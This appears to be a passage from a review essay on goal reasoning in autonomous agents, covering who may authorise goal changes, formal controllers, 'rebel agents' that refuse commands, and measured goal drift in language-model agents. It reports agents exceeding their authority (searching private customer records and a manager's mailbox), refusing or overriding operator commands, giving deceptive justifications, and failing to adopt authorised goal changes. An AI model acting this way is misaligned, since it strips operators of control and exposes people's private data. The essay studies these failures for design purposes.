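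Much the same is true of GDA. ARTUE changes its goals, but its principles and their intensities stay fixed unless somebody edits them or trains the agent. In Cardona-Rivera and colleagues' model, the problem definition includes the rules for changing goals and the invariants that trigger them. Pozanco and colleagues' truck can find a destination that nobody listed, but it judges that destination by three criteria whose weights somebody chose. McKenney and Ruml rightly point out that much of GDA's apparent flexibility is hard-coded, although the costs in their own planner are hard-coded too.

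An agent can reasonably keep its top-level objective fixed while its other goals change. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent's mission from its goals, and notes that an agent can add or modify goals without changing the mission. An autonomous car's destination is a transient goal, while its safety constraints are invariant and apply throughout the journey. On this view, the designer wants the car to be able to change the destination but not the constraints.

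To write a cost function, the designer must choose numbers that make sense in every combination of circumstances, including trade-offs that nobody thought about. To write rules for forming goals, the designer needs a sensible response to each kind of situation, but the rules can give poor results when two situations occur together. The numbers are easier to supply for a small problem with obvious costs, such as Navy Defense, than for a mission whose operator can't say how many surveys a lost vehicle is worth.

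One might argue that an agent must always keep some standard fixed. If it changes its goal for a reason, it has to judge the change by some standard. If it then changes that standard for a reason, it needs another standard, and so on. The chain has to stop somewhere, apparently with a standard that the agent never questions.

The argument shows that every reasoned change needs a standard at the time, but not that the same standard has to govern every change. Suppose the vehicle's safety rule makes it suspend its survey whenever it detects an engine. After retreating from fishing boats ten times, it uses its record of unfinished surveys to relax the safety rule. A month later, after a near miss, it accepts fewer finished surveys. The vehicle keeps each standard fixed while revising the other, and neither is permanent.

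The program that controls when the vehicle makes these revisions has stayed the same throughout, as a critic could point out. But this is true of any program that doesn't rewrite itself, and such a program need not specify what the vehicle should ultimately achieve. The more practical worry is that two standards that keep adjusting each other could drift far from what the designer wanted, and the vehicle would have no fixed standard for detecting the drift.

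A single cost function prevents that kind of drift, but the result of Everitt and colleagues implies that it also gives the agent no reason to correct the function itself. An operator could give a planner like McKenney and Ruml's new costs between moves, but the planner would have no reason to request them unless its model represented the correct costs as uncertain.

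## Who may authorise a change of goal

An agent that can change its own goal can adopt one its operator would reject. Aha describes goal reasoning as "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained". The survey vehicle's operator would probably approve if it retreated from a hostile vessel. But if the vehicle mistook a fishing boat for a hostile vessel, the same process could lead it to abandon a survey that a convoy was relying on.

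Requiring every new goal to fit the operator's intent is difficult because the vehicle needs new goals mainly in situations the operator did not foresee and so has no particular intent for. If the vehicle comes across a drifting lifeboat, and its order to survey the region by Friday doesn't mention lifeboats, it has to work out what the operator would have wanted. It could get this wrong without disobeying any instruction. Aha adds that learning makes the problem harder. After a month at sea, a vehicle that updates its models as it runs may be choosing goals with a model its designers never tested.

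### Limits on when and what an agent may change

According to Aha, most goal reasoning agents follow their operator's commands unless they are in a fully autonomous mode, for example because they cannot reach the operator. Even then, the operator's intent is supposed to limit the goals they consider. This rule protects the operator's authority while the operator can exercise it, but it doesn't help the agent choose well on its own. An underwater vehicle that is out of contact for weeks could make most of its decisions alone, and nobody could correct a bad one until the vehicle next surfaced.

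Designers can also fix the agent's mission and let the agent adjust the goals beneath it, as *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* suggests. If the mission were to find a safe route for the convoy, the survey vehicle could switch to surveying the new route when the convoy changed course. Wording the mission is difficult, because "Survey region B" is too narrow to allow this useful change, while "Protect the convoy" is so broad that it might permit the vehicle to ram a suspicious ship.

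Invariant goals, such as staying out of a forbidden zone, help in unforeseen situations because the ban applies whatever the vehicle's reason for entering. But they only prevent certain outcomes, so a vehicle that never left harbour would satisfy most of them. They can also conflict. If a hostile vessel traps the survey vehicle against the edge of a forbidden zone, the vehicle can't both keep its distance from the vessel and stay out of the zone. The designer can rank the two goals, but then the lower-ranked one is no longer invariant.

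### Approval before a goal is adopted

A person can also check a new goal before the agent commits to it. In a BDI agent, this check naturally belongs between desire and intention. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) calls it an adoption filter, which can test whether the goal is feasible or request a person's approval.

Nowaczyk gives the example of an agent that looks after a fleet of electric vehicles. When a battery overheats, the agent takes on the task of diagnosing the fault and simulates what could happen next. If the predicted risk is above a set limit, a supervising program allows the agent to reduce the vehicle's power, a reversible step that people have approved in advance. If any check fails, the agent leaves the vehicle alone and refers the problem to a person.

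Advance approval works without a person present, but it covers only responses that somebody thought of. Approval at the time can cover any response, if the operator is reachable and has time to answer. The operator's decision also depends on what the agent reports. If the agent reports that a hostile vessel is in range, the operator will approve a retreat, even if the vessel is really a fishing boat.

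The person who approves the goal also needs the authority to do so. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) distinguishes an agent's principal, on whose behalf it acts, from its owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down. The principal sets out what the agent may do in a mandate, and can revoke that mandate. If a navy hired a survey vehicle from a contractor, the contractor could switch the vehicle off, but that wouldn't entitle it to send the vehicle on a different mission. If the vehicle passed part of its task to another agent, that agent's authority would also have to stay within the navy's mandate.

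Ferreira uses the term "agency loss" for behaviour that departs from what the principal authorised or expected, and distinguishes it from ordinary error. It is an error if the vehicle fails to finish its survey because a sensor breaks, but agency loss if it treats an order to watch the strait as permission to follow ships into port, even if it follows them skilfully.

Ferreira argues that an agent cannot be the only authority over its own limits, because it may be compromised or drifting. Approval gates and permission limits therefore need to be outside the agent, where it cannot bypass them. The agent should still narrow its own authority when it is uncertain, for instance by avoiding irreversible actions. A designer could turn this into a simple rule: the vehicle may choose a more cautious goal alone but needs permission for a more ambitious one. But caution can also cause harm, since the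 convoy may have to sail through unchecked water if the vehicle abandons its survey. Ferreira's account is theoretical and includes no experiments.

### Controllers with a formal guarantee

Aha's group used a mathematical safeguard for the vehicles that GRIM controlled in its simulated disaster. A program generated each vehicle's controller from a specification in temporal logic. The controller is a finite-state automaton, which has a limited number of states and moves between them according to what the vehicle's sensors report. In this method, the specification has the form

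φₑ → φₛ

Here φₑ is a set of assumptions about the environment and φₛ is a set of requirements for the vehicle. The program treats the problem as a game against the environment and looks for a controller that meets φₛ under every sequence of events that φₑ allows. If no such controller exists, the designer finds out before launch.

For the survey vehicle, φₛ could include □(ping → ◇safe), meaning that after any ping the vehicle eventually reaches the safe point. No controller can guarantee this if a strong current can hold the vehicle back forever. The designer therefore adds the assumption □◇(weak current), meaning that the current always eventually weakens. If the current stays weak for long enough each time, the program can find a controller that always gets the vehicle to safety.

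If the current never weakens, φₑ is false. An implication is true whenever its premise is false, so φₑ → φₛ remains true whatever the vehicle does. The vehicle could drift into the hostile vessel without violating its specification. The guarantee holds only as long as the assumptions do, and in an unforeseen situation an assumption has often failed.

The controller also relies on what the sensors report, so even a correct controller can't respond to a deviation it has no information about. In one of the group's earlier tests with an underwater vehicle, the low-level control software lost track of the vehicle's motion. The vehicle strayed well off course, and the software did not report this to the goal reasoning agent.

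Aha's system includes some protection against foreseeable problems. Before a vehicle pursues a goal, the controller checks conditions such as whether the vehicle has enough fuel. If it doesn't, it carries out a contingency behaviour, such as landing or returning to base.

These guarantees apply to how a vehicle carries out its goal. A separate component, the mission manager, chooses the goal, so a vehicle could search the wrong building and still meet its specification. A designer could add rules about which goals are allowed, but generating a controller takes longer as the specification grows. Aha reports that the time increases with the square of the number of goals, which makes the method impractical for large teams of robots. GRIM assigns missions to vehicles beforehand to keep each specification small.

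### Agents that refuse a command

The rule that agents change goals only when the operator is unreachable assumes that an operator who is present should have the final say. Coman and Muñoz-Avila coined the term "rebel agents" in 2014 for agents that may object to or refuse a command even then. Aha gives several reasons an agent might do so:

- it has information the operator lacks, which indicates that the plan or goal will fail;
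- the operator or someone else is in danger;
- the command raises an ethical problem;
- the agent gives another goal higher priority for reasons of social justice.

In a 2017 paper, Aha and Coman argue that protest and refusal can support ethics and safety in AI agents as they do in people.

The argument is strongest when the agent has better information than the operator. If the operator orders the survey vehicle into a channel blocked by nets, and the vehicle reports them, the operator will probably withdraw the order because both now have the same facts. Sharing the facts may not resolve a disagreement about social justice, and someone then has to decide whose judgement counts.

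What the agent does after it refuses also matters. *R-HTN* compares rebel agents to guide dogs, which learn to disobey a command that would lead their owner into danger. A guide dog that stops at a busy road prevents one action and leaves the owner to decide what to do next. *R-HTN*'s own agents also look for another way to fulfil the user's intent without violating a directive. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) calls a similar approach constructive non-compliance, in which the agent serves the purpose of a command but refuses to carry it out literally.

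This can be more useful than stopping, but it requires the agent to be right about both the danger and the purpose. If the survey vehicle refuses to enter the closed channel and waits, the operator loses some time. If it guesses that the operator would accept a survey of any channel and spends the night on another one, it may not have enough battery power left for the channel the operator needed.

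Aha expects rebellion to either raise or lower an operator's trust. A pilot might rely more on an aircraft that had refused to fly into a missile's path, and less on one that had refused a sound order. Explanations may help. Aha cites a study which found that using an interface to show operators a goal reasoning agent's models and reasoning could increase their trust in the agent's decisions.

But an explanation can also mislead. Coman and Aha (2018), in *AI Rebel Agents*, discuss agents that justify their rebellion with alternative narratives, "either sincerely or deceptively". Operators rely mainly on the agent's explanation to check whether a refusal was reasonable, so a designer who wanted them to overrule bad refusals would have to prevent deceptive explanations. *Artificial intelligent disobedience* argues for giving AI teammates more agency and also proposes some initial boundaries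 for research on disobedience.

### Control includes changing the goal

An argument in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) counts against some forms of rebellion. The paper defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not already certain to be met, and to achieve them reliably. People must also be able to reset their goals, because circumstances change and some goals fail or stop serving their purpose. Someone who can no longer reset their goals has lost some control, even if their original goals are still being achieved.

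Suppose the operator wants the survey vehicle to move from region A to region B, and the vehicle refuses because it rates A as more valuable. Even if A is more valuable and the vehicle surveys it perfectly, the operator can no longer use the vehicle to pursue a new goal. If every vehicle in the fleet behaved this way, the navy could choose only objectives that its vehicles also rated highest.

The definition doesn't require the operator to dictate every decision. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company whose drivers set their own goals on the road. The company keeps control through constraints and incentives, as long as the drivers' goals contribute to its own. Similarly, a vehicle that retreats from a hostile vessel while out of contact can increase the operator's control, because the operator is more likely to get the survey done eventually. A vehicle that objects to an impossible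 order also helps the operator keep control, since goals have to be attainable.

Objecting is easier to reconcile with the operator's control than refusing. After an objection, the operator still chooses the goal, with better information. A refusal delays that choice if the operator can overrule it, and otherwise transfers the choice to the agent. Such a transfer might be justified if the order were to sink a lifeboat, but the justification would be to protect people other than the operator, who would still lose control.

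### Goal drift in language-model agents

An agent can also depart from its goal without deciding to. Goal drift is an unauthorised departure from an assigned goal over the course of a task, and researchers have recently measured it in agents built on large language models.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, gave each model a goal such as maximising profit. The model then received news and emails in favour of a competing goal, such as reducing emissions, but no instruction to switch. All four models drifted from their assigned goal to some extent. When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1 (maximum drift).

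Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran a version of this test on newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They calculated drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned investment − misaligned investment) / total budget

A fund with $80 million in stocks that fit its goal and $20 million in stocks that don't would score 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2.

Over 30 steps, all the newer models showed no drift or almost none. Only GPT-4o-mini, an older model included for comparison, drifted. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, and they could see its history. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift and generally increased it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal within the ten remaining steps.

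One likely reason for goal drift is that models imitate the pattern of earlier actions. Arike and colleagues replaced an agent's earlier responses with random text and found that drift increased with the number of such responses, although they consider this evidence only suggestive. This matters in practice when one agent takes over another's work, because the new agent can pick up the old agent's mistakes from the log it reads to learn what has happened.

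Menon and colleagues also tested an *authorised* change. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote the system prompt to make reducing emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, though Sonnet's reasoning version usually did. By Chin and colleagues' definition, a developer whose agent ignores a new goal has lost some control, even if the agent is faithfully pursuing the old one. But the researchers changed the original prompt without telling the models, so those that failed may have missed the change rather than rejected it.

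In another experiment, the goal in the system prompt was profit, but the user asked for lower emissions. Models are supposed to give the system prompt priority. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 did so in every run, but the Gemini models and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. When they did, they changed their goal in response to a clear request from a user who lacked the authority to change it.

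### Keeping the goal but exceeding the authority

An agent can also pursue the right goal by unauthorised means. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) describes an agent that has to draft a follow-up email. The contact record it already has is enough, but the agent also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

Cao and colleagues tested 13 models on a benchmark of 648 tasks, each with a permissible way to finish and a tempting shortcut that exceeds the agent's authority. The limits cover which data and tools the agent may use, how far it may go beyond the requested task, and how long it may continue. Nobody tries to trick the agent. The table shows the results for six of the models.

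| Model | Runs that completed the task | Runs that exceeded authority | Runs that completed it within authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

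The models that completed the most tasks also exceeded their authority most often. Llama-4-Maverick rarely exceeded its authority, but mainly because it accomplished little. Ministral-3-14B completed more tasks within its authority than any other model tested, although it is far from the most capable.

These rates come from tasks designed to tempt the agent, so they don't show how often violations happen in ordinary use. Cao and colleagues found at least one successful run within the limits for 86% of the tasks they analysed, which suggests that most violations were avoidable. However, people who checked a random sample of 20 tasks judged the permissible route feasible in only 70% of them. Some limits also come from unstated professional norms, so people can reasonably disagree about what the agent may do.

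Most of the violations involved collecting too much data rather than taking on new goals. A safeguard that only checks changes of goal would miss them, as in the email example, where the agent never changes its goal. That agent would need separate limits on the data and tools it can use, like the external controls Ferreira recommends.

### Telling drift from a deliberate change

An agent changes its goal deliberately when it considers a new goal and adopts it for a reason, with or without permission. Drift involves no such decision. In several of Menon and colleagues' experiments, models correctly identified their goal and still failed to follow it. For example, they put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the low-emission stocks they already held.

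*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the information the model later works with. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the model no longer connects it to the right object. A survey vehicle with commitment drift might lose the goal of surveying altogether, while one with binding drift might survey the wrong region.

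Drift scores based only on behaviour can't distinguish either failure from a principled refusal. In Menon and colleagues' second simulation, for example, a model manages the queue in a hospital emergency department, and its assigned goal is to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages and patient deaths put pressure on the model to drift, and each critical patient in the queue has a 20% chance of dying at every step. Most of the newer models largely kept to the assigned goal, so they scored well. A rebel agent would have had an obvious reason to object, but if it had moved the critical patients forward, it would have scored as badly as an agent that had lost track of its instructions.

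A model's values can also influence when it drifts from its goal. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) identifies value alignment as one of three major factors, along with pressure from the environment and the accumulated history of the task. Drift that looks like forgetting may therefore partly reflect preferences the model acquired in training.

An explicit record of goals helps an engineer distinguish a deliberate change from drift or a fault, because the engineer can look up the reason for the change. If the survey vehicle stops surveying and its record contains no reason, drift or a fault is more likely. A language model's own account is less dependable, because the model can state the right goal while acting against it, so the engineer also has to compare the account with what the model did.

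Even a complete record may not settle whether the change was acceptable. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes it as an open challenge to distinguish an agent that reprioritises because of new intelligence from one that has misread its commander's intent. If the survey vehicle moved to another region because it heard that the convoy had changed course, the record would show that reason. Someone who knew the purpose of the order would still have to decide whether the order allowed the move.
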